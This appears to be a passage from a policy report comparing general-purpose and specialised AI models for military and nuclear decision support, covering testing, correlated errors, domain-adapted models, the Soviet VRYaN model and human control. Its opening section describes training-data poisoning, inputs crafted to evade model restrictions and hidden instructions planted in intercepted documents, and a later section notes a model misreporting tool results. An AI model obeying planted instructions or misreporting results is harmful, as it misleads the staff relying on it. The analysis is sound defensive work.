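The paper also describes dangers to the armed forces themselves. An enemy could plant false or malicious pages in the web text that developers collect, or craft inputs that get around a model's restrictions. It could also recruit some of the many workers who prepare data and rate answers during training. Military systems normally require traceability, a record of everything that went into them from its source onwards, and commercial developers cannot supply one for all their data and labour. Khlaaf and her co-authors conclude that governments may have to keep military AI and personal data completely separate from commercial models. They concede that a model built only for the military would still make mistakes and that attackers could still extract data from it.

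Later evidence supports several of these points. The experiments with 250 poisoned documents suggested that planting text in training data is easier than developers had assumed. The paper also says that the threshold of 10^26 training operations in a 2023 American executive order would probably not identify the models that matter. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer operations than that.

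When Khaitan and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra work on open geometry conjectures, it settled some of them. This contradicts one of the paper's technical claims, that deep neural networks, the kind of program behind all these models, "cannot solve tasks outside of their data distribution and training data sets". The training data may have contained useful methods, but they cannot have contained published solutions, because the problems were still open. Success on unfamiliar problems is still not guaranteed. Mathematicians can check a proof, but a military staff would have no quick way to confirm that a model had reasoned soundly about a new kind of crisis.

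The paper's claim that attackers can always construct an input that works against every existing model is also too strong, because it generalises from attacks on the models of 2023. An enemy cannot directly question a model on a closed network, but staff will feed it foreign press releases, intercepted emails and scanned letters, any of which can contain a hidden instruction. To mislead missile-track software, by contrast, the enemy would have to fake a physical signal or break into the sensor network. Breadth would cause this exposure to hidden instructions even in a model a government built itself, whereas the lack of traceability comes from commercial training.

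Khlaaf and Myers West add that training a model for general tasks increases the number of ways it can fail. They cite the Navy's chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, who did not recommend commercial models for operational use. But the Pentagon has since authorised more AI companies on its most highly classified networks. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the number rose from one to eight on May 1, 2026.

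### One update for every task

The narrow systems the Pentagon has used for years do one task and stay fixed, as Kane and Chaudhry observe, while general-purpose models do many tasks and change every few months. Suppose a headquarters uses one model for 20 tasks, and an update has a 5% chance of making any given task noticeably worse. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one gets noticeably worse is 64%.

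Twenty narrow programs with the same odds would develop as many faults as one broad model. But the staff could update them one at a time and reverse a bad update without touching the other 19. Returning a broad model to an older version also loses the new version's improvements. The headquarters could run both versions if it had enough memory.

Pentagon policy discourages staff from keeping the installed version. A strategy from January 2026 requires the department to adopt leading models within 30 days of their release, and the presidential memo of June 5 set a similar deadline. Checking 3,000 answers for each of 20 tasks would take 5,000 hours, or about 30 experts working full time for that month. Kane and Chaudhry doubt that the Pentagon can run independent tests on the necessary scale. Its central test office has dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. Congress authorised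 a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a governance committee for AI, but by August the Pentagon had missed the deadlines for all three.

Refusing updates is also risky, for narrow models as well as broad ones. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* notes that a model's accuracy drifts when the data change or adversaries adapt.

### When rivals use the same models

If many people consult the same model, they can all repeat its mistakes. Models from different companies also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. More accurate models agreed more often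 on wrong answers, even when different companies had built them.

Part of that agreement may come from the questions rather than from flaws the models share. Some wrong options are tempting enough that people choose them too, and a question whose official answer is mistaken would make good models appear to share an error. But the same pattern appears in programming, where models write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes work by Nogueira and colleagues, who had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs' errors had been independent.

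A standard formula converts correlation into an effective number of independent opinions:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where N is the number of forecasters and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), copies of the same model had a correlation of about 0.68, so ten of them were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found a correlation of 0.77 between models from three different companies. By the same formula, the three were worth about 1.2.

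The figure of 0.77 probably overstates how many specific mistakes the models share. The study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcomes are the same for every forecaster, so three forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief. The study also found no clear sign that the models' bias had spread to human forecasters on Metaculus, though it had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated.

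Shared errors are not always worse than separate ones. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) examines fields such as hiring and lending and concludes that having everyone use one algorithm is less harmful than critics suppose. For nuclear rivals, the effect of shared errors depends on how a war would start. Suppose two states each have a 1% chance of mistaking the other's exercise for an attack. If either state's mistake would start a war, the risk is about 2% when their errors are independent and 1% when they always err together. If war would start only when both are mistaken, the risk is 0.01% with independent errors and 1% with shared ones.

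| | At least one state is mistaken | Both states are mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Same model, same errors | 1% | 1% |

Suppose two rival states each rely on an AI model that is mistaken 1% of the time. If one mistaken state is enough to start a war, sharing a model roughly halves the risk compared with using two models whose errors are independent. If war starts only when both states are mistaken, because a government that sees no threat can reassure one that does, sharing a model makes war a hundred times as likely. Real rivals would give the model different secret documents, so their errors would only partly coincide and both effects would be smaller.

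Shared errors within one government are more clearly harmful, because they weaken its checks without an offsetting benefit. The Pentagon's eight suppliers may provide far fewer than eight independent opinions.

### The case for breadth

Supporters of broad models point out that a crisis raises questions from several fields at once. An adviser may need to know within an hour what a foreign general said, whether a treaty permits a certain flight, how far a new missile can travel and who would succeed a sick leader. Specialists can answer each question, but someone still has to notice when one answer changes the meaning of another.

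Some arguments for AI in nuclear decisions do not depend on breadth. In a January 2025 debate, which Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* reports, the former Pentagon official Sarah Mineiro argued that AI could "expand the decision space" by giving a president more of the half-hour before a missile lands. Her examples were recognising patterns, classifying objects and working out flight paths, all of which narrow software can do. Paul Scharre replied that nobody has training data for a nuclear war and that AI is "terrible at adapting to novelty". Progress since then has weakened his general claim about novelty. His more specific warning still applies, that a system might perform well throughout peacetime, earn its users' trust and then fail in its first real crisis.

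In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) proposes a use that does need breadth. Language models would help planners understand how an adversary might respond to each American option. The system would combine profiles of Chinese leaders, their presumed objectives, the position of all forces and what each side believes is at stake. Asked about a conventional strike on a naval base on Hainan island, it might give a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat this as one input among several.

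Peters argues that refusing to use models would be irresponsible if they can predict such reactions better than people. That is reasonable, but nobody has shown that they can. Any of the four responses would be consistent with the forecast, so even a real strike on Hainan would barely test it. The percentages could also mislead a commander into treating 2% as a measurement. The list of responses may be more useful than the numbers, particularly if it includes one that the planners overlooked.

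A broad model may also identify something for which a narrow one has no category. A classifier with only the categories "missile" and "aircraft" has to label sunlight reflecting off a cloud as one or the other. Its developer can add an "unknown" category, but the classifier still cannot generate possible explanations for what it detected. A broad model with access to the satellite's position and the weather could produce sunlight as an explanation. It could also produce a wrong explanation that sounds just as plausible.

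The obvious alternative to one broad model is to combine many narrow tools, but errors can build up across them. In an interview about AI Now Institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Khlaaf describes military targeting as a chain of different algorithms, each of which passes its flaws on to the next. If five programs are each right 99% of the time and err independently, all five will be right about 95% of the time. A single broad model avoids the handovers between programs, but it may give testers fewer intermediate results to inspect.

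Supporters also suggest using one tool to check another. If a translator makes a serious error in one sentence per hundred and a checker catches 90% of the errors, one per thousand remains. If the checker misreads 60% of those sentences in the same way, at least six per thousand remain. Kim and colleagues found this problem when one model graded others. The grader marked wrong answers as right whenever it would have given the same answers. Checking a broad model against a narrow program that uses different data should therefore catch more errors than checking it against another broad model.

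### A satellite warning during a cyberattack

Imagine an infrared satellite reports three heat sources near a rival's missile bases at two in the morning. A cyberattack has cut the link to the radar that could confirm them. A few hours earlier, generals removed the rival's president, and state television now shows a new leader whom few people abroad recognise.

Missile-track software would compare the heat sources with known launches and score each one within a second. Its developers would know its false-alarm rate, but they would have measured it on an intact network. The software has no input for a cyberattack or a coup.

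A broad model could translate the broadcast and find that the new leader used to command the missile forces. It might find a week-old notice telling ships to avoid a test area, and point out that the warning comes from only one kind of sensor. But it might also combine the coup, the cyberattack and the heat sources into a persuasive story about a first strike even if they were unrelated, and the broadcast could be fake.

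The cyberattack matters even though it is absent from the missile software. In the earlier calculation for a severe crisis, an alarm from a system with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% a day was right about half the time. If the intruders may have corrupted the satellite's data and that raises the rate to 10%, the chance that the alarm is right falls to 1%.

However, an enemy might also cut radar links just before a real strike. If such a cyberattack is ten times as likely on a day of attack as on any other day, the figure rises again to 9%. If engineers then confirm that the satellite's data are intact, it rises to 91%. These inputs are invented, and in a real crisis neither the model nor the staff would have accurate values for them. But a broad model could help by prompting the staff to check the satellite's data link first. The missile software could not do this, and its score would be the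 same whether or not the link was intact.

### Judging each use separately

A third option, besides accepting or rejecting broad models, is to approve particular uses of them. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) recommends assessing whether a system is fit for purpose under the conditions in which people use it. Wood and colleagues give the fullest argument for being specific. They sort military AI into decision support, autonomous weapons, support for operations, and bureaucracy, and show that the problems differ even between systems in the same group. For example, a facial recognition program may work worse for some ethnic groups, while a program that transcribes and summarises intercepted radio traffic won't have that fault but may flag a harmless local expression as a threat.

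One example of a restricted language model is GAMECHANGER, which helps Pentagon staff search the department's policies, which together are more than 100 times as long as *War and Peace*. It uses its language model mainly to find documents and much less to write text, so users read the original wording of a rule. A nuclear staff could restrict a model in the same way, by having it return numbered passages from intelligence reports instead of a summary. If the software copied each passage directly from the report, the model could not invent one, though it could still miss one.

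Wood and colleagues do not explain how to judge a system in its context, which they leave out for reasons of length. They also warn that poisoned training data put nearly all large language models at risk, even in office work. This shows a limit of their approach, because restricting a model's tasks can limit the damage but does not remove the fault from its weights.

Before approving a use, officials would have to write down its task, languages, document types and users, and where its output may go. Software should then enforce those limits, because staff under pressure will otherwise try the same tool on other jobs. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) divides assurance for American defence systems into preparing, establishing and maintaining it, and the last phase continues for as long as the system is in use. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* likewise calls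 for continual testing of models and the workflows around them.

Kane and Chaudhry propose a way to do this without delaying every new model. They would speed up the security review, which checks whether a program endangers the network, and keep a separate, independent test of whether the model does what its vendor claims. Testers would attack the system, observe its operators, and compare each new version with human analysts. The Federation of American Scientists also proposes the first two steps.

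Restricting a broad model removes some of what makes it useful. A system that accepts only Russian official statements would not have detected the broken radar link. A staff could therefore keep a second, unrestricted model and use it only to suggest questions and explanations for people to check, leaving its output out of the assessment itself. Dismissing a bad suggestion would take time. That would matter little in a crisis that lasts a week, but with ten minutes to decide, the staff could follow up only one or two suggestions.

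## Specialised military models compared with general ones

A force can choose a specialised model made for military work instead of restricting a general-purpose model to a few uses. The term "specialised model" covers three kinds of software. A sensor classifier sorts what a camera, radar or infrared sensor detects into categories. A planning program turns a commander's aim into a timetable that fits the available forces. A domain-adapted language model, such as Scale AI's Defense Llama, is a general model with further training on military text. They work so differently that good results from one kind are weak evidence about the others.

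### Sensor classifiers

A sensor classifier learns from labelled examples. If people have labelled a picture "truck", the training program adjusts the weights so that "truck" scores higher than the other categories. In use, the classifier converts its raw scores into percentages that add up to 100, usually by the same formula that a language model uses to choose its next token. Staff set a threshold, and the software raises an alert when the percentage for a category such as "missile launcher" exceeds it. With a lower threshold, the software misses fewer launchers but raises more false alarms.

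The Pentagon's Maven programme started with classifiers of this kind. According to Wikipedia's *Project Maven*, its training data included at least 4 million human-labelled images of military objects. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) describes an early trial on video from a small drone in the Middle East. The software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time after a few days, and about 80% of the time after just over a week and several updates. Developers can improve a narrow model this quickly because they can see its mistakes and know the right answers. But the gain may not have carried over to other places. The 2024 figures for Maven were again about 60%, though on different images.

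An experimental Air Force program shows how badly a classifier can fail when its inputs change. Its developers trained it on images of a missile from one angle, and it did well under those conditions, but its accuracy fell to about 25% when the angle changed, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Its confidence rating was still 90%. Major General Daniel Simpson, an Air Force intelligence official, called it "confidently wrong", according to Air Force Times.

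The formula for the percentages helps to explain this. It compares the categories only with each other. With two categories, a raw score that is 2.2 higher than the other gives

1 / (1 + exp(−2.2)) ≈ 0.90,

or 90% confidence, even if the picture looks like nothing in the training data. Developers can add a separate check for unfamiliar inputs, but the percentage itself does not provide one.

### Planning programs

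*Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes how the US Army's Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool (CADET) worked out the details of a battle plan. CADET used rules from its developers about how army units carry out their tasks, rather than learning from past battles. Officers could change these rules in the field.

The commander supplied a concept with 2 to 20 main tasks, such as seizing a hill, along with the units on both sides and the usable routes. CADET divided each task into smaller ones and assigned units, routes and times to them. It then estimated how the enemy would react, added a response, and updated its estimates of losses, fuel and ammunition. It produced a plan of up to 500 actions in about 20 seconds on a laptop.

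Kott and colleagues tested CADET on five scenarios for which human staffs had already produced plans. A retired officer reviewed CADET's plans and changed at most 2–3% of the entries. Nine judges, mostly serving colonels and lieutenant colonels, then graded plans without knowing whether CADET or a human staff had made them. The researchers added spelling mistakes to some of CADET's plans and removed them from some of the human ones so that the judges could not identify the source from the style.

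*Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (2016) reports that CADET won two scenarios against human planners, lost two and drew one. On a ten-point scale, its plans averaged 4.2 and the human plans 4.4. Each CADET plan took about 0.4 person-hours, compared with about 16 for a human staff. CADET's figure excludes the time needed to enter the commander's concept into the computer, which the researchers assumed would arrive in digital form.

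The test was too small to show that the plans were equally good. Each judge was due to grade four plans, which would give about 18 grades for each side. With a standard deviation of about 2, the difference of 0.2 points has a margin of error of roughly 1.3 points, so CADET's plans could have been noticeably worse or better. The time saving is so large that the small sample leaves little doubt about it.

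Producing plans quickly is less useful if someone has to check many of them. In a 2025 Air Force exercise called DASH-2, AI tools produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* reports that some of the AI's plans would not have worked. If an officer needed five minutes to check each plan, checking all ten would take 50 minutes, about three times as long as the staff spent writing theirs.

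STRATCOM wants to prepare nuclear options in minutes instead of hours, and a program like CADET would suit part of that work. Once a president has chosen an aim, such a program could calculate which bombers can reach a target, when their tankers must take off and whether the missiles would arrive together. Testers can check these calculations against known ranges and speeds.

They could not check the enemy's reactions in the same way. CADET estimated those reactions with rules based on army tactics, and a nuclear version would need rules for when a rival leader retaliates. People would also still have to choose the aim. Kott and colleagues acknowledge that CADET had little ability to devise a strategy and depended on the quality of the commander's concept. They rejected methods from game theory partly because a program that generated its own strategy might not follow the commander's.

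### EdgeRunner 20B

Two studies compare a domain-adapted language model directly with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. In *EdgeRunner 20B* (October 2025), FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues present a model that their company, EdgeRunner AI, built from a small open model by OpenAI. EdgeRunner's model has about 20 billion weights and runs on a good laptop.

The company trained it on 1.6 million questions and answers about military documents and websites. One language model summarised each document, another wrote questions and answers about its passages, and a third rejected or corrected the bad ones.

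The developers also made the four tests they used to compare their model with GPT-5, and they keep the questions secret for national security reasons. They published each model's error rate relative to that of GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting. The next table shows how many more or fewer errors EdgeRunner 20B made than GPT-5 at the same setting, calculated from those figures. "Win" and "loss" mark statistically significant differences.

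| Test | Questions | Low reasoning | Medium reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms (mainly infantry) | 180 | 5% fewer, tie | 27% fewer, tie | 35% fewer, win |
| Combat medicine | 446 | 8% fewer, tie | 32% more, tie | 69% more, loss |
| Cyber operations | 142 | 24% more, tie | 39% more, tie | 9% fewer, tie |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | 5% more, loss | 5% fewer, win | 5% fewer, win |

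EdgeRunner 20B had three wins, seven ties and two losses against GPT-5. FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that it "matches or exceeds" GPT-5 in all but the two losses, but a tie shows only that the test could not detect a difference. On the cyber questions, EdgeRunner's relative error rate at low reasoning had a standard error of 75 percentage points, so a model that made far more mistakes than GPT-5 could easily have tied.

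The wins also need some caution, because at the usual 5% significance threshold, one comparison in twenty will look significant by chance. Dividing that threshold by twelve, the number of comparisons, corrects for this. One win and both losses remain significant after the correction.

The questions for three of the tests came from an adapted version of the process that produced the training data, and three Army officers then checked them. Only the cyber test was written from scratch by an expert, which makes it the most independent test, but it is also the least precise. The absolute scores are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether both models got most of the questions right or most wrong.

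Still, coming close to GPT-5 on any broad test is an achievement for a model with 20 billion weights. On the 5,000 general questions, the two models' scores differed by only about 5% in either direction. The developers also found no significant loss of general ability on six public benchmarks, except in arithmetic at low reasoning effort.

Experiments by FitzGerald and colleagues show that further training can easily damage a model. In one pair of otherwise identical runs, making each adjustment to the weights ten times larger doubled the errors on the general military test. Adding computer-written examples of reasoning also made the results worse. They suggest this was because they were trying to add knowledge rather than improve reasoning.

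### SALUTE

The second study, *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026), comes from researchers at two South Korean universities and the defence company Hanwha Systems, which provided most of the funding. They started with a model of 8 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba and trained it in three stages, first on American military publications, then on 255,000 questions and answers about doctrine and defence news, and finally on pairs of better and worse answers. Each stage also included general material so that the model would not lose its other abilities.

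The test has 973 multiple-choice questions and 2,638 that require a written answer. The original model answered 72% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. The first stage of training raised this to 78.5%, the second to 85%, and the third to 86%.

| Model | Multiple choice | Written answers (out of 100) | General benchmarks (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salute-LLM, 8 billion weights | 86.0% | 64.5 | 64.7 |
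| Qwen3-8B | 77.3% | 55.2 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 78.1% | 62.8 | 69.1 |
| GPT-5 | 92.2% | 72.3 | 82.4 |

Salute-LLM beat every general model of similar size, and even Qwen3-30B, which is almost four times as large. This is good evidence that training on military text improves a small model's military knowledge. But GPT-5 was clearly better, getting about 76 of the multiple-choice questions wrong compared with about 136 for Salute-LLM. GPT-5's lead was even larger on general benchmarks.

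### Why the two studies disagree

EdgeRunner 20B is more than twice as large as Salute-LLM, which could explain part of the difference in their results. The two teams also separated their training data from their tests in different ways. Park and colleagues excluded from the training data every passage that a test question was based on. FitzGerald and colleagues searched for and removed test questions and answers that matched or closely resembled training examples. Their search could miss a differently worded question about the same paragraph, and a model trained on that paragraph would have an advantage on that question.

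The SALUTE test may be biased in GPT-5's favour. The researchers used GPT-5 to screen the questions for validity, and this removed most of them. If the screening tended to remove questions whose official answer differed from GPT-5's, its score on the rest would be inflated. Five defence practitioners later checked a sample of 400 questions and found all of them acceptable, but they did not check the rejected ones.

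On balance, the SALUTE result is more reliable than the EdgeRunner result because its test is more open and better separated from the training data. It does not refute the EdgeRunner result, since neither team tested the other's model.

Both studies mainly measure knowledge of doctrine. A typical question might cover the steps in a planning process or the purpose of a type of unit, and the answer is in a document. Even SALUTE's analytical assessment category, with 69 of the 973 multiple-choice questions, relies on published news. Neither test would show whether a model can judge if a rival is bluffing. A nuclear staff could also give a general model the relevant manual, which would remove much of the advantage of training on it.

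Andrew Markoff, a former Marine and co-founder of the military AI company Smack Technologies, told Defense One that a model needs the knowledge of experienced people, which "doesn't exist in doctrinal manuals".

General models have also advanced since August 2025, and neither study includes Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. A developer who switches to a newer base model must repeat the adaptation and the tests. A more useful comparison would give current general models and domain-adapted ones the same documents and ask both for decisions. *WARBENCH* tested decisions and found that small general models made poor ones, but it included no domain-adapted model. Park and colleagues rule out using their domain-adapted model for real operations or autonomous decision support.

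### VRYaN, a Soviet computer model of the danger of attack

Narrow software can also fail because its designers chose the wrong thing to calculate. In the 1970s the KGB, the Soviet security service, built a computer model called VRYaN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The fullest public account is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a once top-secret report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board.

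VRYaN compared the overall power of the Soviet Union with that of the United States. Its database contained 40,000 weighted items on military, political and economic strength. The designers reportedly chose factors they thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce and natural resources.

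The model fixed American power at 100, so its output was in effect

V = 100 × (Soviet power / American power).

Its experts considered the Soviet Union safe from an American first strike at a score of 60 and preferred 70. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military were to tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's highest political body, reportedly received the results once a month.

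The model calculated only how strong the United States was compared with the Soviet Union, so its score was not evidence of an American plan to attack. KGB analysts had assumed from the start that the United States might strike if it became strong enough. If Soviet power had stayed the same while American power grew by a third, the score would have dropped from 60 to 45 even if American intentions had not changed. The choice of factors was also doubtful, because industrial strength that decides a war lasting years may matter little in one lasting hours.

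No event short of war could easily have shown that VRYaN's score was wrong. When a Soviet satellite mistook sunlight for missiles in 1983, ground radars could contradict it. Radars could not check VRYaN's score this way because it did not report missiles in flight, and a month without an attack was consistent with either a correct or a false warning.

The Advisory Board believed that the score may have influenced Soviet leaders, most of whom had trained as engineers and might trust a model that appeared scientific. It also quoted a 1988 American intelligence estimate, according to which the results might have added to the sense of urgency at KGB headquarters, which had ordered its officers abroad to look for preparations for an attack. A partly censored passage refers to a Soviet pre-emptive strike within weeks of the score falling below 40, but the missing words may qualify it. The Board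 found no evidence that the Politburo had based any contingency plans on the model, and said that the model's influence on the Politburo was "not clear".

East German records support a more sceptical view. In October 1983 Vladimir Kryuchkov, who ran the KGB's foreign intelligence, told his East German colleagues that work on the problem was continuing but no central decisions had been made, according to *About the Talks with Comrade V. A. Kryuchkov* (1983), a document from the Stasi, East Germany's security service. Ten months later, *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) recorded that the KGB had just set up a new division for the work and set aside 300 positions for it, though the division's structure was still provisional.

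*The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) uses such records to argue that the system never put Soviet nuclear forces on a hair trigger. Markus Wolf, the head of East German foreign intelligence, later called the system a "burdensome waste of time". Several Soviet generals also denied that anyone had expected an American attack in 1983.

The two accounts partly describe different systems with nearly the same name. The Board describes a program that scored the balance of power. The East German notes mostly describe a list of warning signs that intelligence officers checked and computers were supposed to help process. The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) lists such signs in politics, the armed forces, intelligence and other fields. The scoring program could have run for years while the larger system remained unfinished.

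The KGB recognised that the watch list had its own weakness. Major General Shapkin warned the East Germans that a large number of Western military measures could mislead them. He added that about a third of the West's nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so a surprise attack might involve few of the signs on the list.

The evidence that VRYaN existed and produced alarming scores is reasonably good, though much of it came from secret sources, but there is only weak evidence that it brought Soviet leaders closer to war. Its design is still a useful warning for anyone who wants AI to measure strategic danger. Even with better data and far more computing power, a modern model could make the same mistake if its developers treated strength as a sign of intent.

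### Choosing between the kinds of model

The table compares general-purpose models with the three specialised kinds. Sensor classifiers and planning programs have separate columns because they need different data and fail in different ways.

| | General-purpose model | Domain-adapted language model | Sensor classifier | Planning program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testability | Possible for one defined use at a time | The same, with doctrine as an easy source of test questions | High, if recordings resemble real use | High for routes and timing, low for enemy reactions |
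| Hardware | Server or data centre for the best models | A good laptop for 8 to 20 billion weights | Usually modest, but must keep up with the sensor | Laptop, in CADET's case |
| Data needs | Trillions of tokens, mostly civilian | An existing model and a large body of military text | Many labelled examples from similar sensors | Rules from experts, and current facts about forces |
| Novelty | Can use a new fact in the prompt, but may reason badly about it | Similar, with weaker general ability in small models | Puts a new object into an old category | Applies its old rules to the new case |
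| Explanation | Gives fluent reasons that may not reflect how it reached the answer | The same | Usually only a score | Can list its rules and calculations |
| Failure pattern | Plausible false statements and answers that vary between runs | The same, plus outdated doctrine | The same error on every similar input, often with high confidence | A consistent plan built on a wrong assumption |

A classifier with fixed weights normally gives the same answer for the same image. This makes its errors easier to reproduce and fix, but staff cannot learn how uncertain it is by running it 20 times. With a language model, they can at least see that an answer is unstable when it changes between runs.

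In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Luke Cropsey, an Air Force general responsible for battle-network programmes, made a good case for narrow uses of AI. He argued that when a task is narrow, operators still have a fairly good idea of what the result should look like and can question an odd one. An experienced pilot, for example, will notice an impossible flight time from a route planner. This kind of check works less well for VRYaN's score, because nobody knew from experience what a score of 45 should mean.

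A planner's explanation can also be hard to follow even when it is complete. Kott and colleagues found that officers had difficulty understanding CADET's charts, although the charts used a familiar military format. They suggested that such charts work well for recording one's own thinking but poorly for presenting someone else's. In a short crisis, a correct chart that takes half an hour to understand may be of little use. A language model could translate the chart into plain sentences, which is one reason developers combine language models with planners.

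### Language models that call specialised tools

In a hybrid system, a language model can use specialised programs as tools. The developer describes each tool's purpose and required inputs in the context window. When answering a question requires a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the context window for the model to use in its answer.

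Markoff, whose company sells an alternative, told Defense One that models like Claude cannot do the detailed time and distance calculations that a large raid requires. This objection applies mainly to a language model working alone, because one with access to a route planner can use the planner for those calculations. A hybrid could also save staff the work of preparing CADET's inputs, which included up to 50 units and hundreds of map features. The commander could describe the operation in ordinary language, and the language model would convert the description into the required format.

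The conversion can introduce new errors. If the language model leaves out an enemy battalion, the planner will produce a plan that would be sound only if the battalion were not there. If a bomber has a range of 3,000 nautical miles (5,556 kilometres) and the language model enters it as 3,000 kilometres, the planner will correctly apply that limit and reject every longer route, so the president will not be shown a workable option. Testing the planner alone would not reveal either error.

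The language model can also misreport a correct result. A classifier might give a 55% chance that a heat source is a missile and a 45% chance that it is sunlight. If the language model writes that "the satellite has detected a missile", the reader won't know how close the two figures were. The language model may also answer from memory without running the classifier.

For a question that needs one tool, the chance of a correct answer is roughly

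P = P(right tool) × P(right inputs) × P(right result) × P(right report),

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps went well. Suppose these are 99%, 98%, 99.9% and 99%. The whole system is then right about 96% of the time. The tool itself fails once in a thousand uses, but the hybrid fails about 40 times. A developer who quotes only the tool's reliability would greatly understate the risk.

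A language model can also give a tool inputs that nobody has tested the tool on. An experienced operator of missile-track software knows that it is meant for ballistic missiles. A language model may use the same software on a slow drone, and the software will still return a high-confidence score. Developers can prevent some of these errors by having each tool reject inputs outside its operating domain.

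Maven already combines several kinds of software. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes the version that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed through exercises. That version gathers data from different sensors, uses computer vision to help soldiers find targets, and passes strike requests up the chain of command. Claude later summarised documents within the same system. If such a system passes on the label "launcher" without the classifier's confidence score, officers further up have less reason to question the label.

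The same connections could catch errors. After the strike on the school in Minab, some targeting experts hoped that automatically comparing the military database with public services such as Google Maps would flag sites for people to review, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. This would help if the public map was more recent than the database and came from a different source.

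Several of these errors are avoidable if users can see a critical tool's results directly, without relying on the language model to relay them. The screen can show the exact inputs and the tool's result beside the model's written answer, so an officer can see "3,000 km" or "55%". Missile-track software should run continuously and report directly to the warning centre, whether or not a language model has called it. The language model could still add comments, but it could not suppress a warning or change the score. If the model failed or lost its connection, the warning software would keep working.

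## Whether human review makes up for model errors

A model's errors can go uncorrected even when a person makes the decision, because people can decide without checking the information they are given. Officials usually respond to doubts about AI's reliability by saying that a person will make the decision. Showing a tool's raw result beside the model's text helps only if officers look at it and can act on what they find.

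### What human control can mean

Human control over a nuclear decision can refer to three activities. Authorising an order means forces act only when a person with the authority tells them to. Reviewing a recommendation means someone considers the model's advice and can reject it. Checking the evidence means going back to the radar data, satellite image or original statement to see whether it supports the advice.

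Suppose a model misidentifies water trucks in a satellite image, reports that a rival is fuelling its missiles, and recommends sending bombers into the air. An adviser finds the recommendation sensible for a country whose rival is fuelling missiles, and the President agrees and authorises the order. Although two people control the decision, neither catches the error because neither has looked at the image.

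The usual military terms for human control concern authorisation. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet from a Washington research and advocacy group, gives the Pentagon's definition from 2012. A human is "in the loop" if a weapon system needs a human operator to select and authorise the targets it engages. A human "on the loop" can stop the system, which can attack without human input. A program that only writes assessments engages no targets, so a government can keep a human in the loop in this sense whatever software prepares the advice. Shanahan also distinguishes the launch order from the assessment, review and consultation before it, and says the international consensus concerns the authorisation and execution of launches.

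### What governments have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have endorsed human control in some form. The Arms Control Association lists no pledge by North Korea or by Israel, which does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons. The table shows whether each state's wording covers decision support.

| State | What it has endorsed | Does it extend to decision support? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing" the President's decisions (2022 and May 2026) | Yes, through "informing" |
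| United Kingdom and France | Human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use (2022) | Yes, through "informing" |
| Pakistan | "Meaningful human control" over decisions on nuclear use, and a 2024 summit text that includes "informing" | Yes, through the summit text |
| Russia | A "decisive role" for human judgment in the nuclear field (2026) | Unclear |
| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024), and human control of the relevant weapon systems (2025) | Not explicitly |
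| India | Human control over "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" (2026) | Unclear |

The November 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi is the only one of these that the United States and China made together. Scharre and Depp, in War on the Rocks, call China's agreement "a valuable first step" and add that much work remains.

American law on AI in nuclear decisions is narrower than American policy. In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress said that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use. Execution begins after the President has decided, so this principle does not cover a model that distorts the President's briefing, although the executive branch's own promise about "informing" decisions could. The presidential memo of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomy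 in weapon systems so that the use of AI respects the chain of command, according to the Washington Examiner, but a directive on weapon systems may not cover software that summarises reports.

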